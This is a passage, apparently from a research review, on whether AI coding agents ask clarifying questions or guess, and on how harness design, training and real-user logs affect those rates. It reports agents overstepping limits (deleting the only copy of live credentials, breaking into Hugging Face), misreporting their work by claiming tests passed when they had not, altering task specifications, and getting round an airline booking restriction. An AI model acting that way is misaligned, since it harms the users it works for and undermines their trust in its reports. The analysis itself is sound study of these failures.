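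Ask rates are the hardest figures to compare across studies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* drew its tasks from those made by Pu and colleagues, and ran three of the same models with a question tool on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the earlier study, their rates on office tasks were 87%, 79% and 32%, respectively. The order of the models is the same, but Sonnet's rate differs by a factor of more than three. The selection of tasks may explain some of the difference, and details of the set-up probably explain some too. It would be unwise to treat a published ask rate as a fixed property of the model.

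## Experiments that change the product around the same model

Moving a model from one product to another changes its instructions, tools and permissions, but not its weights, the numbers that training sets. If a model asks about the parser's fallback value in one product and guesses in another, its training cannot be the whole cause. Several studies from 2026 use this reasoning. Some run one model in several products, while others keep the product and change the instructions or add a component. Several of the studies count out-of-scope actions instead of questions, so they provide only indirect evidence on the dispute.

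If a model behaves differently when the product around it changes, the product matters, but the change doesn't show how the model would have behaved after different training. Developers may also train a model inside their own product, where it may learn to ask when it sees that product's instructions and tools. If it then asked less in another product, the difference would look like an effect of the product even though it came from training.

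The harness also affects how well a model solves problems, though not by much for recent models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists SWE-bench Verified scores from 64.9% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in four harnesses. Rates of asking and overstepping vary proportionally far more between harnesses.

### Out-of-scope actions in four products

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle ordinary requests in four coding products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. The tests used six models and 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a live system's credentials. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In the paper's illustration of this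 scenario, the agents in three of the four products deleted the credentials.

During each run, a small program intercepted shell commands, such as those that delete or move files. Agents can edit files without the shell, so the researchers also collected each product's own log of tool use and compared the folder before and after the run. Fixed rules for each scenario then determined whether the agent had crossed a boundary. An action counted as a crossing only if it was unauthorized and either changed something or read from a sensitive location.

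Two reviewers checked 50 of the runs. The rules had flagged 25 of these as out of scope, and the reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags. They found no violations that the rules had missed, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

Qu and colleagues switched off approval prompts in all four products, so the results show what the agents did when no permission rule stopped them. The study did not measure how often the agents asked. The paper lists an agent asking "can I disable SSL verification?" (a security check on connections) among the kinds of overreach its rules fail to catch, although most users would be glad the agent asked first.

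### Removing the statement of consent

The study's best-known result comes from a smaller set of 76 scenarios in Claude Code. Each scenario had two versions of the user's prompt, one with a block headed "Scope of consent" that spelled out what the agent was authorized to do, and one without it. The files and scoring rules were identical, and the researchers didn't change Claude Code's own system prompt.

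Without the block, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0.0% (0 of 76) to 17.1% (13 of 76) for GLM-4.6, a non-Anthropic model. It rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

This experiment keeps the model and the product fixed and changes what the user says, so it is closer to a comparison of complete and underspecified tasks than to a test of product design. It shows that these models can mostly stay within a boundary when the user states one, but sometimes overstep when they have to infer it, and most users leave them to infer it.

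The effect is probably much smaller in general. In the full set of 500 scenarios, the researchers varied how explicitly the prompt stated the boundary, along with four other features such as the number of distracting files. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a gap of 2.6 points that could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues say that the 76 scenarios were hand-picked and give an upper bound for cases sensitive to the wording. A statement of consent probably makes a big difference in some scenarios and very little in most. Qu and colleagues instead describe the smaller figure as diluted by the other variations, but varying other features at random shouldn't by itself shrink an average effect.

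### Changing the product and changing the model

Three of the models ran in all four products, so readers can compare the effect of switching products with the effect of switching models. The table gives the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
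| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

For these models, the product appears to affect the rate more than the choice of model does. Rates range from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. Switching products changes the rate by up to 26.6 points for Sonnet, 11.6 for MiniMax and 9.0 for GLM. Switching models changes it by up to 15.9 points in Claude Code, 8.1 in Codex CLI, 4.3 in OpenHands and 3.1 in Gemini CLI.

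The two largest swings both depend on the 27.7% rate for Sonnet in Claude Code, which is doubtful. The paper gives the sample as 500 runs, but no whole number of runs out of 500 comes to 27.7%. It also reports only 14 violations of the most serious kind for this combination, while its other figures imply that 8.8% of runs had at least one. Both percentages would fit a sample of about 159 runs. If we leave this combination out, switching models within Claude Code changes the rate by only one point instead of 15.9, while switching products still changes Sonnet's rate by 9.3 points, so the product effect is still the larger one.

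It is less clear why OpenHands differs. Qu and colleagues credit its policy of asking the user before continuing, but they had turned its confirmation mode off. Its instructions or the design of its tools may be responsible. Agents completed 75% of the tasks in OpenHands and 70% in Claude Code, so the OpenHands agents weren't avoiding trouble by doing less.

A second study, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also finds that the harness matters more than the model on average, but that one behavior stays with the model across harnesses. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B in three open harnesses and measured 11 kinds of fault, from creating files nobody requested to failing the task. On code-writing tasks, GPT-5's average fault rate was 8.5% in smolagents, 10.0% in OpenHands and 19.4% in Agno. Within any one harness, the best and worst models differed by at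 most six percentage points.

But GPT-5 altered the function description supplied with the task in 50.5%, 59.3% and 31.0% of runs in the three harnesses, more than twice the rate of either other model in each. The harness changed how often GPT-5 did this but never eliminated it, and the behavior presumably came from something in GPT-5's training. Do and colleagues also gave the agents special guidelines and purpose-built tools, which reduced faults by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands.

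### Asking when the target is unclear

The study by Ji and colleagues is more useful for the dispute because it counts questions. They built 69 kinds of infrastructure tasks, such as deleting an old code branch or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior. They wrote 32 versions of each task's instruction, combining four levels of clarity about what the user wanted done, four levels of certainty about which object the user meant, and two levels of possible damage. At the vaguer levels, a phrase such as "the old one" could refer to several objects. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so only the wording could account for differences between versions.

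The main result in the abstract is boundary violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages cover only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. A violation means the agent changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than necessary.

The agents worked without approval prompts, but they could end by asking a question. How often they did so depended heavily on the model.

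| Harness and model | Ended with a question | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs where it acted | Did only what was intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% | 58% | 19.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% | 56% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% | 56% | 36.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% | 56% | 21.4% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% | 68% | 15.5% |

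Switching the model within OpenCode, an open-source harness, changes the ask rate by almost 37 points. Switching the harness changes it by 21 points for Codex-5.1-mini and six for Haiku. Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask is "primarily a model property" and that the harness affects whether it shows. For out-of-scope actions, by contrast, the product had the larger effect. Neither ranking is secure because only two models were tested in a second harness, but the ask rate, which is more relevant to the dispute, appears to depend more on the model.

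Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped in almost the same share of runs. In OpenCode, it more often described what it would do and then stopped without acting or asking. In Codex, it completed fewer tasks correctly. The extra questions seem to have replaced these harmless dry runs and some correct work rather than bad guesses. An agent can therefore ask more often without being safer. In this study, a question ended the run, so the agents had no chance to use an answer.

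The agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not often enough. Among runs where they acted, the share in which they did only what was intended fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one. They barely reacted to the possible damage, acting in 65.5% of low-impact cases and 64.0% of high-impact ones, even though under the decision rule asking is more worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm.

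Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex-5.1-mini asks more in Codex because that harness has a dedicated question tool, but they didn't test this by adding or removing the tool. OpenAI might also have trained the model in the Codex harness, where it could have learned when to ask. Both explanations fit the results, but only the first would mean that the product alone caused the difference.

### Giving agents a question tool and telling them to use it

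Giving an agent a question tool does not seem to be enough to make it ask. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran tasks from HiL-Bench in commercial harnesses with their standard instructions. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity have built-in question tools, and the researchers added one to OpenCode. None of the agents used these tools much. In some cases the harness strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started building. Training the model to ask could not remove that restriction.

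Trinh and colleagues then added written guidance on when and how to ask, stronger wording in the system prompt, and a second question tool for the three products that already had one. The share of tasks that Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved at least once in three attempts rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The biggest improvement came from telling the agent that it must ask and would fail otherwise.

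Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%. The forceful wording added about one question per attempt. The agent responded more to a rule against filling gaps from patterns in the existing code, which suggests that it had not been asking because it thought it could work out the answers itself.

The Codex result is the strongest evidence so far that a product can get a model to ask questions when it seldom does so by default. No training took place between the two measurements. GPT-5.5 also solved 32% of HiL-Bench's coding tasks in SWE-agent, the original benchmark's research harness, so the 7% in Codex can't reflect a lack of ability unless the two tests used very different mixes of tasks. The smaller gain in Claude Code suggests a default that is harder to change, though it isn't clear whether that default comes from Opus or from Claude Code's remaining instructions.

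Neither change would necessarily suit ordinary work. HiL-Bench excludes gaps that an agent could fill by guessing, so an agent that refuses to infer anything loses little there, but in a normal project it would ask many unnecessary questions.

### A separate component that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tried to improve the model's judgement about when to ask without retraining it. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, using two setups. In the first, a single agent did the coding and decided when to ask. In the second, one agent searched and edited the code while another watched the record of its work for signs of missing information. The single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks, and the pair solved 69.4%.

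*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a programmer's blog post about the study, reports that the model solved 54.8% of tasks with the shortened issue and nobody to ask, and 70.4% with the full issue. The separate component therefore recovered nearly all of the loss from shortening the issue.

The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging about three questions on each of those. On the rest, it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% the model solved with nobody to ask. These figures imply that the pair solved about 66% of the tasks where it did ask, compared with about 45% for the model alone. The second agent was therefore fairly good at picking out the tasks where an answer would help. The other tasks also came from shortened issues, so it would be more accurate to say that the model could solve them despite the missing detail than to describe them as already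 clear, as the blog post does.

The blog post gives no overall ask rate for the single agent, so it doesn't show whether the extra eight points came from asking more often. Timing may explain part of the difference. About 44% of the single agent's questions came late, after it had committed to an approach, while the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

As in *DelegationBench*, the task a model is given seems to matter. A model asked only to look for gaps can notice ones that it overlooks while trying to finish the work.

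With the same design, how much an agent asks still depends on the model. According to the blog post, the open model Kimi K2.6 matched Sonnet's 69.4% solve rate with the separate component, but it asked far more, with questions on 87% of tasks and an average of 8.7 questions. As with the separate question-writing model, every test task was underspecified, so the experiment didn't measure needless interruptions.

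A rival design suggests that the component itself could be improved. *CONTRA* (2026) first searches widely for possible questions, then filters out those that aren't worth asking. Its developers compared it with the Edwards and Schuster method on a benchmark of unclear programming requests, using four models and allowing five questions. *CONTRA* had the best balance of necessary and unnecessary questions with every model. Its developers also report that it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands did with the same underlying model. They were testing their own method, but the comparison with the two products again shows that asking behavior can change while the model stays the same.

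### Where the default comes from

These experiments are strong evidence against a strict version of the carry-over claim, which holds that training without a user determines how an agent behaves when a user is available. GPT-5.5 went from one question in every two attempts to almost five per attempt with no new training. A product team can use instructions or a separate component to work around whatever habits the coding benchmarks encouraged.

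These studies support the part of the separate-training claim that concerns prompting, but they don't test the part about training models to ask. If developers had already trained their models to ask reliably, a product would hardly need to tell them that they will fail unless they ask, or to use a second agent to point out the gaps.

A weaker carry-over claim therefore remains plausible. Training may leave the model with a default of proceeding, which it follows unless the product or the user instructs otherwise. This would explain why DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs in the infrastructure study, and why models overstepped more when the consent statement was missing. The default would also matter in practice, because few users write such statements and many never change a product's settings.

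But the default could have a different source. It might come from preference training that rewards finished answers, or from the text the model first learned to code from. The product's standard instructions can also contribute, since none of these experiments runs a model without a harness. Holding the model fixed separates the product's influence from the model's, but it doesn't separate the effects of the different things that went into the model.

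## Records of how agents behave with real users

In most of the experiments so far, researchers made up the tasks and simulated the users. Records of real sessions show what happens when people bring their own work, although nobody controls who uses which agent for what. The largest records come from coding agents, mainly Claude Code, and differ widely on how often it asks. Claude Code asked in about one turn in six on the most complex work, by Anthropic's count, and in about one turn in 30 in a collection of public logs.

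### Anthropic's count

For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compared questions and interruptions per turn in about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Claude itself made the classifications, including how complex each user's goal was. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but its privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions.

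On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. These values come from an Anthropic chart, as reported in *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic. Anthropic puts the margin of error below 0.9 percentage points. It also reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on these goals as on the simplest ones, which implies a rate below about 8% for the latter.

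Anthropic suggests that Claude therefore has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may have affected the result. A simpler possible explanation is that complex work probably involves more decisions per turn, so even an agent with no sense of its own uncertainty would have more occasions to ask.

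### What Claude Code stops for

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The table below doesn't list finishing the work as a reason, so the percentages presumably cover only stops where Claude needed something from the user. The last column marks which stops count as clarifying questions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Clarifying question? |
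|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | No, it concerns what is happening |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | No, it concerns access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | No, it concerns permission |

The largest group, questions that offer the user a choice, is the hardest to interpret because it includes choices that most users would rather leave to the agent. Only the user can answer "Should the parser return null or zero?", but most users would rather the agent decided for itself whether to use a loop or a lookup table.

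If the headline 16.4% includes all these kinds of stop in the same proportions, Claude clarified a vague request in only about 2% of turns on the most complex goals, or about 8% if every choice between approaches also counts. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic doesn't report the reasons separately for complex goals.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and less often because Claude was slow or excessive (17%) or because requirements had changed (5%). Claude could presumably have gotten some of the missing context earlier by asking a good question.

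### What the public logs show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool made by Entire.io and stored the logs in public repositories. The collection was first released in April and had more than tripled by September, to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and the figures on asking cover only those.

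Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, whether it wrote all, some or none of the code that users kept. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, more often than it asked for clarification, whereas Anthropic found the reverse. After 45.7% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance.

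The pushback figure includes messages that don't indicate a missed question, such as "this still doesn't work" when the user had been clear and the code was wrong. It also includes messages from users who changed their minds, which no earlier question could have revealed. A fairly small language model labelled the prompts. On a test set of 100 prompts, it agreed with human reviewers 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all.

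Claude asked more often when it had more to decide. It asked in 6.8% of turns when users wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when they wanted it explained or tested.

### Why one count is 3% and the other 16%

Baumann and colleagues call their 3% ask rate much lower than Anthropic's 16.4%. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic's figure covers only the most complex goals, while theirs covers everything, including requests to commit a file.

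The two studies also seem to count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with Claude Code's question tool and appear to count uses of that tool. That count would miss a question Claude asks at the end of a message, such as "Which value do you want?" Anthropic had Claude read the sessions, so its count probably includes such questions and perhaps some polite closing remarks.

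The users differ too. The median turn in the public logs lasts about 20 seconds, less than half as long as in Anthropic's data, so the agent has less to ask about in each turn. The most common type of user in the logs is what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who gives precise instructions and corrects details. An agent may need to ask such a user less.

Whether Claude Code seems to ask enough depends on which count is closer to the truth. Claude Code sessions in public logs have a median of five user messages. If Claude asked in 3% of turns, independently each time, about 14% of five-turn sessions would contain a question. If it asked in 16.4% of turns, 59% would. In the records that Liu and colleagues examined, 56% of opening instructions had gaps, and an agent could have filled about half of those gaps from the project. So perhaps a quarter of sessions, or somewhat more,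 need a question. By that estimate, Claude asks too little in the public logs, and Anthropic's rate on complex goals could be more than enough. This comparison mixes different groups of users and counts every question as useful.

### What users complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined user complaints across 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 28% of the sessions came from the April release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and most of those took place in code editors such as Cursor.

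GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass discarded almost half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200. An episode can fall into more than one of the groups below.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
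| The agent broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% | It built infinite scrolling instead of separate pages |
| It misreported its own work | 23% | It claimed that tests had succeeded when they had not |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% | The code no longer compiled |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | It blamed a cache for a fault in particular files |
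| It went beyond the request | 10% | It changed code when the developer had only asked about it |
| It ran a command wrongly | 3% | It used an incorrect path |

The agent misread the developer's wishes or went beyond the request in about a third of episodes, after allowing for overlap. A clarifying question would have helped in only some of these. The clearest missed questions, in about 12% of all episodes, are where the agent misread a request because the developer had left a significant gap in it. These include the scrolling example, where the developer asked for pagination, which could mean either design, and the agent picked the wrong one.

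The 12% is approximate, because the labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. It probably also undercounts wrong guesses, since an episode counts only if the developer objected in the chat. If the agent chose null for the parser and nobody noticed, the log looks like a success. Developers may also fix a wrong guess themselves without mentioning it.

In the largest group, agents broke rules that the developer had already stated, so they didn't need to ask anything, only to follow the instruction. Sometimes the rule was to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent kept asking after repeated complaints. The same records therefore contain agents that failed to ask when they were missing information and agents that asked when told not to.

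Most of these failures wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust without damaging anything. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 were failures to respect permissions more than failures to ask for clarification, because the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it could do, such as by finalizing a release without confirmation.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of failures per user message fell. Faulty code and misdiagnosis made up a shrinking share of the failures, while broken rules and misreported work made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and finished work because those are easier to measure than whether an agent follows a developer's rules. This explanation resembles the incentive argument, but they don't test it. Asking could best prevent failures in which the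 agent misreads the developer's wishes, and the share of episodes with this kind of failure showed no significant trend among either editor users or command-line users.

### Asking often about the wrong things

None of these studies measures whether the agent asked the question that mattered, and an agent can ask many questions without asking that one. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a small example in which a person worked with coding agents to speed up kernels, which are small programs that do heavy computation. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop.

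The large improvements all came after the person asked a question that sent the agent to examine a different part of the system, or rejected a limit it had claimed. None followed a message that gave the agent information it lacked. The agent could have made the decisive measurements all along, but it had no reason to look. A better clarifying question probably wouldn't have helped, because nothing was missing from the request. Yet by a simple count, this agent consults its user frequently.

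This is only one project, with an unusually persistent person in charge, but it fits the other records. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches, and users most often interrupted it to provide missing context or corrections. An agent can therefore ask often, mostly about options it has already thought of, and still not notice an assumption it is making.

### What users and products contribute to the numbers

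Users choose how closely to supervise an agent, and that choice affects the records. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent then and seldom needs to interrupt, so a low interruption rate can reflect close supervision. The comparison between Claude's questions and users' interruptions therefore depends partly on how many newcomers are in the sample, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

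Users also choose which tasks to give the agent. A developer who has learned that the agent guesses may write longer instructions or keep ambiguous work for themselves, and either would lower the ask rate without any change in the model. The overall ask rate could also move because the mix of work changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up covering about 400,000 sessions, found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.

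In the same follow-up, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Anthropic counts choosing what code to write as part of carrying out the work, so the parser's fallback value would probably count too. The figures therefore don't show whether Claude leaves the important choices to people, because they don't separate choices that Claude should have raised with the user from choices it was right to make alone.

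Products affect the numbers too, as the experiments with different harnesses showed. Besides its question tool, Claude Code has a Plan Mode, which gives users a chance to object before any code changes. Baumann and colleagues found that leaving Plan Mode was the agent's last action before 14.7% of user interruptions, though it made up only 0.1% of all the agent's actions. Many users evidently read the plan and stopped the agent there. For them, the plan served the same purpose as a clarifying question, but these cases appear in the records as interruptions, not questions.

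The public logs also come from an unusual group. Developers had to install a new tool and agree to publish their sessions, so the logs exclude most company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If a developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, the tool didn't save the session, so the logs probably leave out some of the agents' worst guesses.

Anthropic's data covers far more people, but the company is using its own model to classify the behavior of its own product. It also has a commercial interest in the results, since it advises other developers to train models to ask, as it says it does. In its guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that when Claude has to classify every conversation in a sample, it picks an answer even where the evidence is weak. The autonomy study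 reduced this risk by allowing answers such as "not inferable", but nobody outside the company has checked its classification of questions. Errors could make the true ask rate higher or lower than the published one.

### No differently trained model to compare with

Despite these problems, the records show that deployed agents do ask questions. The public logs alone contain 8,601 uses of the question tool, and agents also ask in Anthropic's much larger sample. If agents simply carried over the habit of working without a user, they would almost never ask, so the strong form of the carry-over claim is wrong, at least for Claude Code.

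The weaker form of the claim is that training on tasks without a user makes agents ask less than they otherwise would. These records can't test that, because they include no version of the same model with different training. Suppose Claude Code asks in 3% of turns. It might have asked in 6% if it had been trained on fewer automatically scored coding tasks. Or those tasks might have made no difference, and the 3% might be due entirely to Anthropic's separate training or to the product's instructions. The logs would be the same in each case. Laboratory ask rates can't provide the missing comparison either, because researchers deliberately left information out of most of those tasks.

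Baumann and colleagues found that the ask rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while agents became more capable. This is only weak evidence against the idea that each gain in coding skill makes agents ask less, because separate training could have offset such an effect, and the users, tasks and product also changed during that time.

Data that Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may allow a sharper before-and-after comparison. The data summarize about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic chose the dates to fall on both sides of a model release so that METR could compare usage. Because the two groups of conversations are close in time, the users and the product should differ less between them. But a new model differs from the old one in many parts of its training, so even a clear jump in the ask rate wouldn't show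 which part caused it.

Another approach is to give several models the same recorded work. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used language models to extract what each user wanted, what the user would accept, and what prompted each request. A simulated user then responded to the new agent based on this information. Resending the original messages wouldn't work, because each one responds to what the first agent did. For example, a complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. The researchers used this method to rank five models, all run in the same harness, on 58 recorded tasks.

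This solves part of the problem, since every model gets the same users, tasks and product. But the five models still differ in far more than their training for asking, and the ranking doesn't measure how often they asked. Its scoring even gives them a reason not to. Kim and colleagues multiply the share of goals achieved by

*(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)*

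where both counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent three further messages, an agent that achieves everything with three scores 1. An agent that asks one extra question, and so needs a fourth message, scores 0.8 unless the answer saves a correction later.

The simulated user also has no information beyond the recording. If the original agent silently chose null for the parser and the developer never commented, the recording doesn't show which value the developer wanted. This would be a good question for a new agent to ask, but the simulated user would have no recorded answer.

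## What developers say and publish about their training

Companies that train models know more about where a model's habits come from than anyone can learn from logs. They publish launch announcements, with the test results they want customers to see, and system cards, which report on a model's safety testing. These documents are good evidence of a company's aims but weaker evidence of how well it achieved them, because the company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. OpenAI's documents from autumn 2026 contain a lot about whether its agents overstep and almost nothing about how often they ask what the user wants.

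### Tests in the launch announcements

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, has 40 rows of test results. Six are listed under alignment, and the other 34, including six on coding, measure ability. OpenAI doesn't describe any of the 40 as letting the agent question a real or simulated person. One or two might still allow it, since OpenAI doesn't list the components of the two composite indexes and barely describes its internal tests.

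The tables omit SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI dropped in February 2026, and SWE-Bench Pro, which it recommended until July. OpenAI does change the benchmarks it targets, but it dropped these two because they were flawed, not because they gave the agent no user to ask. Where prompts left out requirements, OpenAI could instead have added a simulated user who knew them, as Trinh and colleagues did with tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

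For FrontierCode, a newer coding test, OpenAI gave the model instructions similar to some of those in Codex, its coding product. They tell the agent to inspect nearby code and follow established conventions. An agent that did this would get the parser's fallback value right whenever the project had a convention for it. The instructions OpenAI published don't cover what to do when there is no convention.

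OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests on mental health and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts to the model over a long conversation. The coding tests therefore probably lack a simulated user because of a choice or an inherited convention, not a technical limit.

The tests that OpenAI advertised for GPT-6.2 in November look similar. In *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, the news site CoinGape lists gains on professional tasks, scientific work, coding and everyday tasks, but mentions no test of how well the model consults its user.

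Some developers do report tests with a user. The best known are τ-bench and its successor τ2-bench, in which an agent serves a customer of a business such as a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemma 4, a family of open models, includes only one test of agentic tool use, τ2-bench's retail tasks. The largest version scored 86.4%, compared with 6.6% for the older Gemma 3. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with no user to ask, also rose, from 29.1% to 80.0%, so a developer can improve on both kinds of test at once.

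A good τ2-bench score doesn't show that a model would ask about the parser, though. A shop's agent can't change an order until it knows which order the customer means, whereas a coding agent can always produce some code without asking. In tests by Pu and colleagues, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less often on coding tasks than on tool-use tasks.

Tests with a user can also be faulty. Princeton HAL's *Provider*, a table of results for Google's models, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original airline tasks of τ-bench and 71.8% on a "clean" version. Even a sound task may have a debatable right answer. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's launch announcement, in which an airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy bookings and the expected response to a change request is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 instead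 upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which Anthropic called "insightful (and legitimate)". An airline that meant to rule out such changes might see this as a way around the restriction.

### What the companies say they train for

Launch tables show only what a company advertises, and public descriptions of training are short. OpenAI says in the Astra system card that the model works through many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, the company's published principles for model behaviour, and is taught "what common sense looks like in agentic environments". Training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks. OpenAI also trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which tells it when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it strengthened its alignment training after its agents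 broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

These penalties fall between the incentive argument and the separate-training claim, because training on a task can also penalise how the agent does it. A penalty for unauthorised actions discourages reckless guesses on a live server. It wouldn't help with the parser, because the user authorised the agent to edit the code, and writing null is an ordinary edit.

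OpenAI's clearest statement about clarifying questions is in the launch announcement, which says that Astra fills routine gaps from context and "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". This is close to the decision rule for when a question is worth asking, but it leaves out the burden on the user. OpenAI says Astra does this better than earlier models and gives examples, but it doesn't report how often Astra asks, either on tasks with a gap or on complete ones. Astra's score on the current HiL-Bench leaderboard is well above that of every model in the original HiL-Bench paper, which gives the claim of improvement some outside support.

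Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude on ambiguous scenarios also lacks a before-and-after measurement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) reports gains in agentic coding over the previous Opus model and no new concerning alignment properties. However, the blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic attributes the model's weakness in biology partly to poor judgement of a task's scope, which leads it to over-engineer. A model with that fault may not notice when it should ask how much the user wants, but Anthropic was explaining biology results, so this is only weak evidence about coding.

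### Ways to ask in Codex and Claude Code

In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits when a decision is consequential. With the parser, it could ask whether to return null or zero, write the rest of the fix in the meantime, and choose null if no answer came.

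This reduces the downside of asking, because the user can answer at a convenient moment and the agent loses little if nobody does. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also trains the model this way. If it did, an unanswered question would carry almost no penalty, and by the earlier arithmetic, asking would be worthwhile even if only a few percent of training attempts had a user. The feature also relies on the model to judge which decisions are consequential, and a fallback value can look routine until another part of the program depends on it.

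Claude Code's question tool and Plan Mode interrupt the work more, because the agent stops for the user's reply.

Codex also has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the agent's restricted workspace and blocks any it considers unsafe. A company can use this to send users fewer permission requests. But like any permission check, it can't show the agent which fallback value the user wants.

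### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI publishes much fuller figures on overstepping. In one set of tests, agents worked in realistic office applications such as email and project management software. Ambiguous instructions and some similar-looking resources made mistakes easy, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows the share of runs with an unintended outcome, with and without the confirmation policy in the agent's instructions.

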